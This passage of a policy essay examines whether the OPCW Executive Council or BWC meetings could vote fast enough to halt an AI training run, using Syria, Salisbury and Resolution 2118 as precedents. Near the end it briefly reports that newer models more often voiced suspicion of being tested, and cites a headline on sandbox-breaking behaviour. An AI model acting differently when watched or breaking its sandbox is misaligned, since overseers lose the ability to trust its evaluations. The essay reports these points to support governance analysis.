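The OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016) records how the sponsors got their majority. The United States submitted a draft on 5 October 2016, and Russia submitted a rival one the next day. On 14 October the United States moved to suspend the session, and the motion passed by 23 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. Suspending a session is a procedural matter and needed only 21 votes, whereas a condemnation would have needed more than 23.

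The suspension gave diplomats four more weeks. Spain circulated a compromise on 3 November that left out an American reference to sanctions, according to VOV's *Watchdog condemns Syrian government, IS use of banned chemical weapons*. The Director-General reported on its cost six days later, as the rules require, and the United States withdrew its own draft. Consensus failed mainly because of Russian objections, according to The New Arab's *Watchdog slams Syrian regime, IS for toxic arms use*. The sponsors put the text to a vote once they saw they had an overwhelming majority.

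Twenty-eight members voted for the condemnation, four voted against (Russia, China, Iran and Sudan), and nine abstained, including India, Pakistan and South Africa. If one supporter had abstained instead, the condemnation would have failed, even with 27 votes in favour and four against.

Russia's ambassador, Shulgin (2016), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* that his government could not agree to express deep concern about the investigators' conclusions. Under consensus, that objection would have blocked the decision. Because the Council could vote, the sponsors only had to weaken the text until 28 members would support it, which still took 37 days from the first American draft. That would be quick enough for an AI halt condition, but the 37 days don't include the time investigators took to attribute some of the attacks to Syrian forces.

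### The Salisbury vote

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and on 16 March asked the OPCW's Secretariat for help, a request that did not require a Council vote. Russia had no part in the investigation. It called a special meeting of the Council for 4 April and proposed that the two countries investigate together.

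Only six members supported Russia's proposal. They were Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails to Muster Support for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning* (2018). Fifteen members voted no, 17 abstained, two were absent and one was not entitled to vote, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* (2018).

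Russia would have lost under almost any voting rule, but the abstentions could have been a problem for Britain too. If Britain had asked the Council that day to declare Russia responsible, it would have needed the 15 states that voted no and 13 of the 17 that abstained, or about three-quarters of the abstainers. Some of them might have supported a British text, since a state could dislike a joint inquiry and still doubt Russia's innocence.

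### Who may name a culprit?

In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which had just blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's fact-finders could still establish that an attack had happened, but nobody had authority to say who was responsible.

Cannock writes in *International Justice Trends in Microcosm at the OPCW* that eleven countries, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, then asked for a special session of the Conference. On 27 June 2018 the Conference ordered the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The order covered cases in which fact-finders had found that an attack had likely occurred and the earlier mechanism had not reported. The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do the work.

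#### The case against the decision

Russia argued that the Conference had given itself a power that the treaty does not grant and that states could add only by amending it. It said that assigning blame was a matter for the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia also pointed out that 111 of the OPCW's 193 members had not supported the decision. Of those 111, only 24 voted against it, 27 abstained, and 60 were absent or had not registered for the session.

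Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer, makes a more careful case in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (2020). A vote can follow all the rules and still be invalid if the organisation lacks the power to take the decision, as the International Court of Justice found in a 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization. He argues that the treaty lets the Secretariat check which weapons a state possesses, but that deciding who used a weapon in a war is a different kind of task. Under the treaty, doubts about compliance also go to the Council and the Conference. In his view, the Conference upset this division of roles by giving the Secretariat the task of deciding who used a weapon.

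#### The reply

Supporters can point to the treaty's wording, which says that the Conference may make decisions on any matter related to the treaty and must review compliance, and that the Secretariat must carry out functions the Conference delegates to it. Orakhelashvili quotes these provisions and concedes that the Conference's broad powers might allow it to set up its own arrangements for assigning blame.

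The team's limited role also answers part of his objection, because the staff had not taken over the governments' job. According to McLeish's *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, Director-General Fernando Arias said when the team published its first report that the team established facts and had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. The Council and the Conference would decide what to do with the report.

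The supporters seem to have the better legal argument, because a power to delegate functions would mean very little if it covered only tasks the treaty already gives the Secretariat. Still, they were plainly adding something new. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program* defends the team's work but accepts that assigning blame was outside the treaty's original directive.

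The team kept working, but the dispute over it has continued. Becker-Jakob (2019), in *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, called the team a step in the right direction that had drawbacks. Members had usually adopted decisions by consensus before 2018, but at the November 2021 Conference they held four roll-call votes. They voted 102 to 12, with 18 abstentions, to approve a budget that included money for the team. Russia tried to remove the paragraphs about the team from the annual report, and Laos said it did not accept the team's existence as settled.

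Several governments abstained in those votes to protest against the loss of consensus, according to *OPCW*, Quinn's (2021) summary of the session. In the Council, abstentions would count against a proposal, so governments that dislike voting could help block a finding on an AI model without having any view about the model.

### Ltamenah: from the attack to the sanction

The team's first report covered three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, which affected at least 106 people. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third. This is the only case that the OPCW has taken from an attack to a sanction against a member.

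| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 24 March 2017 | – |
| Conference orders the Secretariat to identify perpetrators | 27 June 2018 | 460 |
| Investigators report | 8 April 2020 | 651 |
| Council condemns Syria and sets a deadline | 9 July 2020 | 92 |
| Director-General reports that Syria has not complied | 14 October 2020 | 97 |
| Conference suspends some of Syria's rights | 21 April 2021 | 189 |

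The whole process took 1,489 days. Three-quarters of that time, 1,111 days, passed before the investigators reported.

#### Time spent on evidence

A dispute over who could investigate caused some of the 1,111-day delay. The Joint Investigative Mechanism still existed when the attacks took place, and might have identified the perpetrators if Russia had not vetoed its renewal. Another body received the authority to do so about seven months after the veto.

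Setting up the team also took time, whereas a permanent team could have started at once. In March 2019, more than eight months after the Conference's order, the Director-General was still reporting that the Secretariat "is establishing" it.

But the team's next case was hardly faster. A helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib on 4 February 2018, and the team published its findings 1,163 days later, on 12 April 2021. The team had already been working for much of that time. Syria claimed to have material about the incident but did not share it despite requests for access, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

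The investigators had an unusual advantage in the Ltamenah case. The OPCW had kept samples of the chemicals Syria gave up after 2013, and the sarin from the attacks shared a chemical signature with them (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*). The investigators could link the attacks to the Syrian government's stock even without its cooperation.

#### Time spent on deciding

The Council voted 92 days after the report. On the day the report came out, the Netherlands urged the Council to meet as soon as feasible, and the Council's rules would have allowed a vote within about three days. Instead, members took up the report at their regular July session and voted on the session's third day. The pandemic made meetings difficult that spring, and the sponsors probably needed some of the time to find 28 votes.

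The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made and stored them, and to fill the gaps in its original declaration. It also ordered inspections twice a year at two Syrian air bases. On the 89th day Arias told the Council that Syria had submitted nothing.

The next step was up to the Conference, which split its annual session in two because of the pandemic. It dealt with the budget in late 2020 and left Syria for the second part, which opened on 20 April 2021. Members failed to agree on a consensus text, so they voted on the second day.

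Waiting for the Council and the Conference to meet took 281 days, about 19 per cent of the total. The deadline given to Syria took up most of another 97 days. Members spent almost none of this time voting, so a different majority would not have made the process much faster. More frequent meetings and a shorter deadline would have helped.

The Council's condemnation took 1,203 days, or more than three years. This is the relevant figure for an AI halt condition, because a finding would have to come before any sanction. Even if the Council had voted on the day of the report, the finding would have come far too late to stop a training run.

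### Thirty states that voted the same way twice

According to Masterson, the Council's 2020 condemnation of Syria was the OPCW's most formal finding against a state since the treaty entered into force. The accusers had stronger evidence in some respects than in 2016, because an OPCW team had now traced the sarin to Syria's own stock, but they won only one more vote.

The voting lists in the 2016 report and the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) help explain why. Of the 41 members, 32 sat on the Council both times, and 30 of those took the same position in both votes. Twenty-one voted yes twice, three (Russia, China and Iran) voted no twice, and six (Algeria, Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa) abstained twice. Ghana moved from abstention to yes, and Sudan moved from no to abstention.

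The two texts were different, so governments may have had separate reasons for each vote. But most members apparently voted according to the positions they already held on Syria, and evidence is very unlikely to have been the main influence.

Votes on AI could be less predictable at first, because most governments have not yet taken a position on who should be allowed to train which systems. That would probably not last long if the United States and China each had allies to call on. A state proposing a decision would then have to win over states such as India and South Africa, which did not support the Council's findings on Syria even though Syria is not a great power.

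### What if the rules had been swapped?

The Conference suspended Syria's rights with 87 votes in favour. If it had used the Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, the motion would have needed 129 of 193 votes and would have failed.

Even if all 34 abstaining states had voted yes, the motion would have had only 121 votes, which would not have been enough, because 57 members did not vote. Of these, 43 had not registered for the session, including 20 of the African group's 52 members. The Trench lists the other 14 as absent, including any that had lost their vote over unpaid dues.

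The next table applies each body's rule to the other body's votes.

| Vote | Yes votes | Needed under the actual rule | Needed under the other body's rule | Result under the other body's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, November 2016 | 28 | 28 | 22 | Adopted |
| Council, April 2018 | 6 | 28 | 14 | Rejected |
| Conference, June 2018 | 82 | 71 | 129 | Rejected |
| Council, July 2020 | 29 | 28 | 22 | Adopted |
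| Conference, April 2021 | 87 | 68 | 129 | Rejected |

The Conference's decisions to create an investigation team for Syria and to suspend the country would both have failed under the Council's rule. The rule is workable in the 41-member Council because members usually attend, and all 41 took part in the 2016 and 2020 votes. In the 193-member Conference, enough countries stay away to block almost any decision under it.

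The Conference's rule has the opposite weakness, since a decision can pass with few votes. Eight yes votes would have been enough to condemn Syria in 2016, against the four no votes, if the other 29 Council members had abstained. A finding with so little support might be legally valid, but the accused state could easily dismiss it. Russia similarly dismissed the 2018 decision, even though 82 states had voted for it.

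### Did the sanction change anything?

The Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights. Seven months later, Arias reported that Syria had not completed any of the measures the Council had demanded.

Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by his government. The new authorities opened previously undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's time. His government had declared weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to AP (2026).

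In 2020 the Council demanded that Syria declare the weapons it was still hiding, and these discoveries support the majority's judgement that it had some. They do not prove who attacked Ltamenah, but they make the Assad government's denials even harder to believe.

On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, ending a suspension of more than five years. Sixty-seven countries sponsored the decision. In November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Council to consider the question, and the decision states that it sets no precedent, according to *OPCW Restores Syria's Rights After Five Years of Suspension* (Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, 2026, in Arabic). The suspension marked Syria as a violator and gave the new government something to regain, but there is little sign that it influenced the old government.

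### Accusations against a great power

Members have handled accusations against Russia differently. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a Russian flight in August 2020, OPCW tests showed that he had been exposed to a Novichok nerve agent. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries put four questions to Russia. Russia put its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, and neither side was satisfied with the answers. In November, 55 countries issued a joint statement, but the Council made no finding.

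Ukraine and Russia have accused each other of using chemical weapons since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a riot-control agent that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say who had used the CS.

The Conference's 2018 order to identify perpetrators applied only to Syria. In the same decision, members declared that perpetrators should be identified wherever an attack occurs, and in OPCW (2025) Arias described this as a general principle. But the declaration does not instruct the OPCW to investigate, and the OPCW has not attributed any of the alleged attacks in Ukraine.

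Some of this restraint may be justified, because investigators can't easily work on an active front line and it may be hard to prove which side released a chemical that both could have. But the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings did not happen on a battlefield, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the use of a nerve agent in both. The Council still made no finding against Russia in either case.

#### Russia loses its seat

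Russia has not sat on the Council since its term ended in 2024. Its support in Conference elections fell from 65 votes in 2023 to 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026, according to TASS (2026). It can still attend meetings as an observer, and it used its right of reply at the March 2026 session (OPCW, 2026).

Replacing an opponent helps the accusers reach 28 votes only if the new member votes yes. Poland will take one of the two seats Russia was competing for. It voted yes in both 2016 and 2020, so a similar proposal would probably gain a vote.

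The effect on consensus is greater. When the Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, Russia had no seat from which to object. A smaller group of members can agree more easily, but the absent state may feel less obliged to respect its decisions. If the United States or China lost its seat in the same way, the Council could more easily find against one of that country's AI developers, but it would have more trouble getting the finding accepted.

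### The money runs short

The OPCW may also lack the money to investigate. In late November, member states still owed about €20 million in contributions for 2026, a quarter of the budget. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior-Matter told the Conference that all divisions of the Secretariat had been asked to pause operational activities from 1 December while the organisation reviewed its plans for 2027. The figures come from TASS (2026), which does not name the countries that paid late.

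A government can withhold this year's contribution without losing its vote in the OPCW. The Council could approve an investigation in three days, but the Secretariat might not have the money to send anyone.

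## Are the decisions of either body binding, and could they reach AI training?

The OPCW's Executive Council could not order a state to stop training an AI model, even with enough money and the 28 votes needed for a decision. It can ask a member to correct a breach of the CWC, and the Conference can suspend the member's rights if the member refuses. BWC meetings cannot impose penalties. Neither treaty bans training a general-purpose model, so neither body could treat such training as a breach.

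A finding, the legal duty to act on it, and what the state then does are separate things, though people often confuse them when they ask whether a decision is binding. For example, the Council condemned Syria in July 2020, but Syria's duty not to use chemical weapons came from the treaty it had joined in 2013. The Council added only a request with a deadline, which the Assad government ignored.

### What BWC declarations commit states to

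The final declarations of BWC Review Conferences are political commitments, so a state that ignores one does not automatically break the treaty. For example, many states do not submit the yearly information about their laboratories that the conferences have requested.

A declaration can still have some legal effect, because Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. This rule is also customary law, so it applies to countries such as the United States that never ratified the Vienna Convention.

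BWC states have used declarations in this way. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, and Iran proposed an amendment in 1996 to add it. The parties never adopted the amendment, but that year's Review Conference declared that any use of biological weapons would effectively violate Article I.

The declaration carries weight because no participating state objected to it. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat certain resolutions of the whaling commission as agreements on interpretation because not every party had supported them, and in particular Japan had not. If BWC states used Rule 28 to outvote an objector, they would get their declaration sooner but would have trouble using it against that state.

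Declarations state general rules and do not settle individual cases. The parties may still judge an alleged breach together, but the BWC does not oblige states to obey their decision.

### What the OPCW can do to a member in breach

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a series of steps for dealing with a breach. Paragraph 36 of Article VIII gives the Executive Council's powers, and Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance*, gives those of the Conference.

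| Step | Who takes it | When | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request that the state put matters right by a deadline | Council | It has doubts about compliance and has consulted the state | A request, though ignoring it opens the way to suspension |
| Inform all members, refer the matter to the Conference or recommend measures | Council | It thinks further action is necessary | None directly |
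| Restrict or suspend rights under the treaty | Conference | The state has missed the Council's deadline | Loses those rights until it acts to meet its obligations |
| Recommend collective measures to members | Conference | Banned activities may seriously damage the treaty's purpose | Depends on which members follow the recommendation |
| Bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council | Council or Conference | The case is particularly grave (and, for the Council, urgent) | None unless the UN acts |

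The OPCW can't expel a member, however serious its breach. Trapp (2019) writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the collective measures do not include military force, which remains a matter for the Security Council. Trapp, who advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, also wrote that members had never invoked Article XII. They first did so in 2021, to suspend Syria's rights.

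Lawyers disagree about how far OPCW decisions bind members. Orakhelashvili argues that OPCW bodies cannot bind states as the Security Council can, and that the Executive Council has no decision-making power of its own over compliance. Trapp describes the Conference's 2018 decision on identifying perpetrators in Syria as legally binding. The two views may be compatible, because that decision mainly instructed the Secretariat, and a governing body can normally instruct its own staff. But when the Executive Council wants a member state to change its behaviour, the treaty only gives it the power to make a request.

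It is not entirely clear that the Council has the power to determine whether a breach has occurred. Trapp recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. He infers from the Council's voting rule that it does have this power, since the negotiators wanted prompt decisions that one state could not block.

In 1993 the US State Department took a narrower view, arguing that the Council's duty to "address any concerns" about non-compliance after a challenge inspection did not authorise it to decide whether a violation had taken place. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2014 article in an American law journal, notes that the department called the clause a compromise with developing countries that wanted an international body to decide. This view is harder for the United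 States to defend now that it has asked the Council to condemn Syria, but an American government could revive the argument if the Council ruled against an American AI developer.

A halt agreement could avoid most of these problems with one clause that obliges each party to stop a training run once a named body finds the condition met, and makes that finding conclusive for every party. The duty to stop would then come from the agreement itself, so the body would not need a general power to give orders. Whether a finding is binding therefore depends more on how states write the agreement than on whether the body decides by consensus or by vote.

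#### From the state to the company

The state would still need a law that let it stop the developer. The CWC requires each member to apply its bans to people and companies on its territory, but many members were slow to pass the necessary laws. The United States delayed its legislation, which also delayed the declaration of its chemical industry. According to Trapp, almost a third of the first declarations due from members were still missing at the end of 1999.

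In 2003 the members adopted an action plan with a two-year timetable for national laws. Ten years later, 97 members had still not taken all the measures needed to carry out the treaty in full. The OPCW usually called these failures implementation deficiencies and offered help, which was sensible when a government lacked lawyers or money. An AI agreement could not allow that much time, so states should have to pass their laws before they join. Otherwise a government could accept a finding that the halt condition had been met, then say it had no legal means to stop a company from training.

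### How Resolution 2118 bound Syria

The Council's 2013 plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons became binding because the UN Security Council ordered Syria to follow it. The process began with a deal that was not legally binding.

The United States and Russia announced their framework on 14 September 2013. Hayashi (2018), in *Benefits of a Legally Non-Binding Agreement*, argues that it was not a treaty, partly because neither government signed it and much of it records what they "expect", "believe" and "intend". But they did commit to submitting a draft decision to the OPCW within days and to working for a Security Council resolution reinforcing that decision.

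The OPCW Executive Council and the UN Security Council both acted on 27 September, 13 days later. The CWC did not yet apply to Syria, so the OPCW could not rely on the treaty alone. That evening the Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution requiring Syria to comply with every part of the OPCW decision and to give inspectors unfettered access, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2013). The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013) includes the OPCW decision as an annex.

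The foreign ministers who had negotiated the framework described the resolution differently. John Kerry of the United States called it legally binding, while Sergey Lavrov of Russia stressed that the Security Council had not adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. Trapp nevertheless places it under Chapter VII.

Kerry and Lavrov could both be right. In the resolution's preamble, the UN Security Council cited Article 25 of the Charter, under which members must accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1971 that this duty is not limited to decisions under Chapter VII. Syria therefore had to obey, but the resolution set no penalty for refusing. It said the Council would impose Chapter VII measures in that case, which would take another vote.

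#### What the order achieved

Trapp reports that a joint OPCW–UN mission eliminated Syria's declared stockpile in about a year, but the order worked less well against what Syria had hidden. The OPCW decision let any member name a suspicious site, which the Secretariat then had to inspect unless the Director-General thought an inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection, even with the 31 votes that can stop a challenge inspection.

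No member had used this power when Trapp wrote. The Director-General instead set up missions with Syria's consent, under terms of reference that the members had never negotiated. Trapp suggests that governments avoided the formal procedures because they thought them politically risky and feared that a failed investigation would damage them.

The threatened penalties did not follow either. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution to impose sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat was still sending monthly updates to the Security Council more than ten years after the original resolution (OPCW, 2024).

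The great advantage of this route for AI is that the Security Council can act on any threat to international peace, so it could order a halt to a training run without a treaty on AI. The Council is probably the only existing international body that could do this. Duties under the UN Charter also override those under other treaties.

But the United States and China, which host the leading developers, are both permanent members of the Security Council and can veto its orders. Either could block an order against its own companies or those of an ally, as Russia blocked action against Syria. An order might still work against a developer in a country without such protection, or if the United States and China had agreed on it beforehand, as the United States and Russia did over Syria in 2013.

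### Two powerful members miss a deadline

The CWC gave its original members until 29 April 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons and allowed extensions of up to five years. In December 2006 the Conference gave Russia and the United States the full five years. The United States had warned earlier that year that it did not expect to finish by 2012.

Russia had declared about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed about 60 per cent of its stockpile and the United States about 90 per cent, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both countries were about to miss the treaty's deadline for destroying their stockpiles, one of its central obligations.

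Members negotiated for more than a year over how to respond. They could have amended the deadline, but Trapp argues that this would have made the delay look normal. They dismissed Article XII as unwise because they wanted the late countries to keep cooperating. In December 2011, the Conference decided that these countries were to continue the work, set planned completion dates, report on their progress and receive visits from the Council. The same arrangements covered Libya, where sanctions and civil war had interrupted the work.

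The decision uses the word "compliance" only twice, both in the preamble. Iran objected that the Conference should have recognised a case of non-compliance, reported it to the UN and set a strict time limit. Iran had political reasons to embarrass the United States, but its description was accurate.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, more than five years after the final deadline, and the United States finished in July 2023, more than eleven years after it. Neither country lost any rights in the OPCW.

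Power does not fully explain this leniency. Albania, with a stockpile of only 16 tons, also missed its deadline in 2007 without ever requesting an extension. It finished by July and does not seem to have faced sanctions either. Albania, Russia and the United States all admitted they were late and kept destroying their weapons, while Syria denied having weapons it was still hiding. The OPCW's patience also produced results, since the three late countries all finished destroying their stockpiles.

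Cooperation is a weaker explanation for what happened after the Salisbury poisoning. Russia was not cooperating, yet the Council sent it no request with a deadline. Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons programme in its official statements but, according to Trapp, never formally pursued it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance.

The 2011 approach would not halt AI training. A government could admit that its developer had crossed the agreed line, promise to comply as soon as possible, and report regularly while the run continued, but the model would exist by the time it complied. A halt agreement should therefore set the deadline for stopping in advance, because in later negotiations the state concerned would have good reason to ask for more time.

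### Would training a model break either treaty?

Whether either treaty's ban reaches AI depends on what counts as a weapon, which both treaties define broadly, by purpose. Under the CWC, a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Trapp explains that this general purpose criterion lets the ban cover chemicals not yet discovered. The BWC similarly covers any biological agent or toxin that has no peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to use it for hostile purposes.

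A trained model is a large file of numbers, so it is neither a chemical nor a microbe. A general-purpose model also isn't equipment designed to deliver a weapon, even if it could help somebody make one. The criterion keeps the treaties applicable to new weapons, but not to every tool that could help produce them. The BWC would cover a harmful virus designed with AI, but not the model used to design it.

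There are some stronger arguments for applying the treaties to AI:

- A government that trained a model in order to develop biological weapons would break the BWC, because the training would be part of a weapons programme.
- CWC members may not assist anyone "in any way" with a banned activity. A government that knowingly gave a dangerous model to a group making chemical weapons would very likely violate this rule.
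- BWC states must take any necessary measures to prevent people on their territory from developing biological weapons. Someone could argue that this obliges a government to stop a company from releasing a model that would help them do so.

The last argument is the most promising because it does not depend on anyone's hostile intent. But the BWC lets each state choose its own measures, so a government could reply that it had required the company to restrict access or block dangerous requests. Reading this duty as an obligation to stop training before anyone has used the model would be a considerable stretch.

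In the AI test case, nobody has made a weapon or plans to make one, so there is no breach of either treaty on any ordinary reading. If a state requested a challenge inspection of the data centre, the Council could reasonably stop it as clearly outside the scope of the CWC.

Discussions of AI uplift often concentrate on engineered diseases, but the CWC, which the OPCW implements, applies to toxic chemicals and not to bacteria or viruses. Both treaties cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, and the CWC covers them whatever their origin. The OPCW can therefore deal with only a small part of the danger. The BWC fits the danger best, but unlike the OPCW it has no inspectors or council.

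Some governments might try to stretch the OPCW's mandate without amending the treaty. The Conference has already used its general decision-making power to do something the treaty does not mention, when it removed the first Director-General, José Bustani, in 2002. An international labour tribunal later set the decision aside and awarded him damages because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. But it did not find that the Conference had exceeded its powers, and it recognised the Conference's broad competence over problems within the treaty's scope. A ruling on a model's ability to help build chemical weapons might just fit within that scope, but a ruling on biological weapons would not.

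### Amendments and new agreements

Governments could give either body authority over AI in several ways, and each has its own voting problem.

| Route | What it takes | Which states it binds |
|---|---|---|
| BWC amendment | Acceptance by a majority of parties, now 95 | Only those that accept it |
| CWC amendment | Support from a third of members for a conference, then yes votes from a majority of members, no votes against, and ratification by all that voted yes | All members |
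| Technical change to the CWC's annexes | A favourable Council recommendation and no objection, or a decision by the Conference | All members |
| New protocol or separate treaty | Whatever its negotiators agree | Only those that join |

The CWC has 193 members, so an amendment needs at least 97 yes votes, and a single no vote defeats it. This means one state can block new rules, even though members can outvote a state that breaks the existing ones. A state that votes yes can also block an amendment by failing to ratify it. For example, if the United States voted for an amendment on AI and the Senate then refused to approve ratification, the amendment would not take effect for any member.

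The procedure for technical changes is easier. Members used it in 2019 to add the family of nerve agents from the Salisbury attack to the treaty's lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. But the procedure covers only administrative and technical matters, so it plainly could not be used to give the OPCW power over AI training.

A BWC amendment or protocol would be easier to bring into force, but it would not bind the states that refused it. For a protocol, states would also have to negotiate provisions on AI, along with much of what they failed to agree on in 2001.

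#### Borrowing the Council

The most practical route is a separate halt agreement that names a body to decide whether the condition has been met. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a good precedent. It assigned inspections of its non-nuclear members to the existing International Atomic Energy Agency, which could accept because its statute lets it apply its checks to other agreements when the parties ask.

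The CWC has no equally broad clause. The Council may use powers that the treaty gives it or that the Conference delegates to it. It may also make agreements with states and other organisations if the Conference approves. These powers might allow the OPCW to lend staff or laboratories to an AI body, but they are much less likely to allow the Council to rule on a different treaty. Orakhelashvili, who thinks the OPCW exceeded its powers just by identifying chemical attackers, would surely object to such a ruling.

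Membership is also a problem, because Council members that had not joined the halt agreement could vote on whether another country must stop training, while some of the agreement's parties would have no seat. Israel, which has a substantial technology industry, could not stand for election because it has signed the CWC but never ratified it.

Negotiators would probably do better to create a new body modelled on the Council than to use the Council itself. The new body could use the same 28-vote rule, but all its voters would be parties to the agreement, and nobody would have to amend the CWC. It would take longer to set up, since it would need its own staff, budget and procedures. The BWC has no body worth copying for this purpose.

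### Leaving the agreement

A state can escape its duties under either treaty by withdrawing, with three months' notice for the BWC and 90 days' notice for the CWC. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state itself decides whether they have. No state has left either treaty.

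If a government gave notice of withdrawal on the day a council ordered a training run to stop, it would have to keep the run paused for 90 days. After that, the company could lawfully continue from where it left off. A country that believed it was in a race with a rival might accept that delay.

A notice period can also fail to delay a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also requires three months' notice, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it revived the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed it had only one day left to wait.

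An AI agreement could require a year's notice before a state leaves and keep any existing halt in force afterward. To discourage withdrawal, its parties could also refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that left, much as CWC members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Such a ban would do the most harm to countries that import their chips, and much less to the United States, whose companies design many of them.

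## Could either body judge evidence of AI uplift quickly enough?

The OPCW's Executive Council could probably rule on the AI test case within three weeks if states had already given it the authority and the specialists. At the speed of its Syria decisions, it would take from about five weeks to two years. A BWC meeting could in principle be as quick, but it would reach a finding only if the developer's home state agreed.

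The evidence may be a bigger problem than the timetable. A laboratory can test a sample for sarin, but experts can only estimate uplift, and they can disagree in good faith about the same results. Most of the results also belong to the company under suspicion.

### What developers report

A council would probably start with the developer's system card, which describes the tests run on a new model and the model's risks. Leading developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, judge whether each model has reached them, and add safeguards if it has.

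Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards, CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which even a well-funded team could normally develop only with very rare expertise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) has a level similar to CB-1, called "High", for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

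Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, including Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Based on the public evidence, outside reviewers agreed in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

Existing models would already meet a halt condition copied from CB-1, but in Anthropic's judgement none of its models would meet one copied from CB-2. The negotiators' choice of threshold could therefore matter more than any later vote.

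The decision could also depend on how the threshold is worded. CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company thinks its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A council applying the old wording to the same models might well have decided that they met it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new wording ignores ways AI could help other than by replacing experts.

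#### How developers reach their judgements

Many of the tests are question-and-answer benchmarks that a computer can grade. These are quick to repeat and easy to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, they made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

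For CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on experts who work with the model and judge its advice. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three of them assessed its help with chemical weapons. If two of those three had changed their minds, Anthropic might have had to reconsider its conclusion. The reviewers also thought that the human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

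Test results are also harder to rely on for the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, after the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and another outside group had tested the underlying model. Both versions more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A state that distrusted a reassuring result could reasonably cite this as grounds for ignoring it.

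#### With or without safeguards?

States would also have to agree whether to judge a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to the public and blocks most requests about biological research, while Mythos is available only to approved users.

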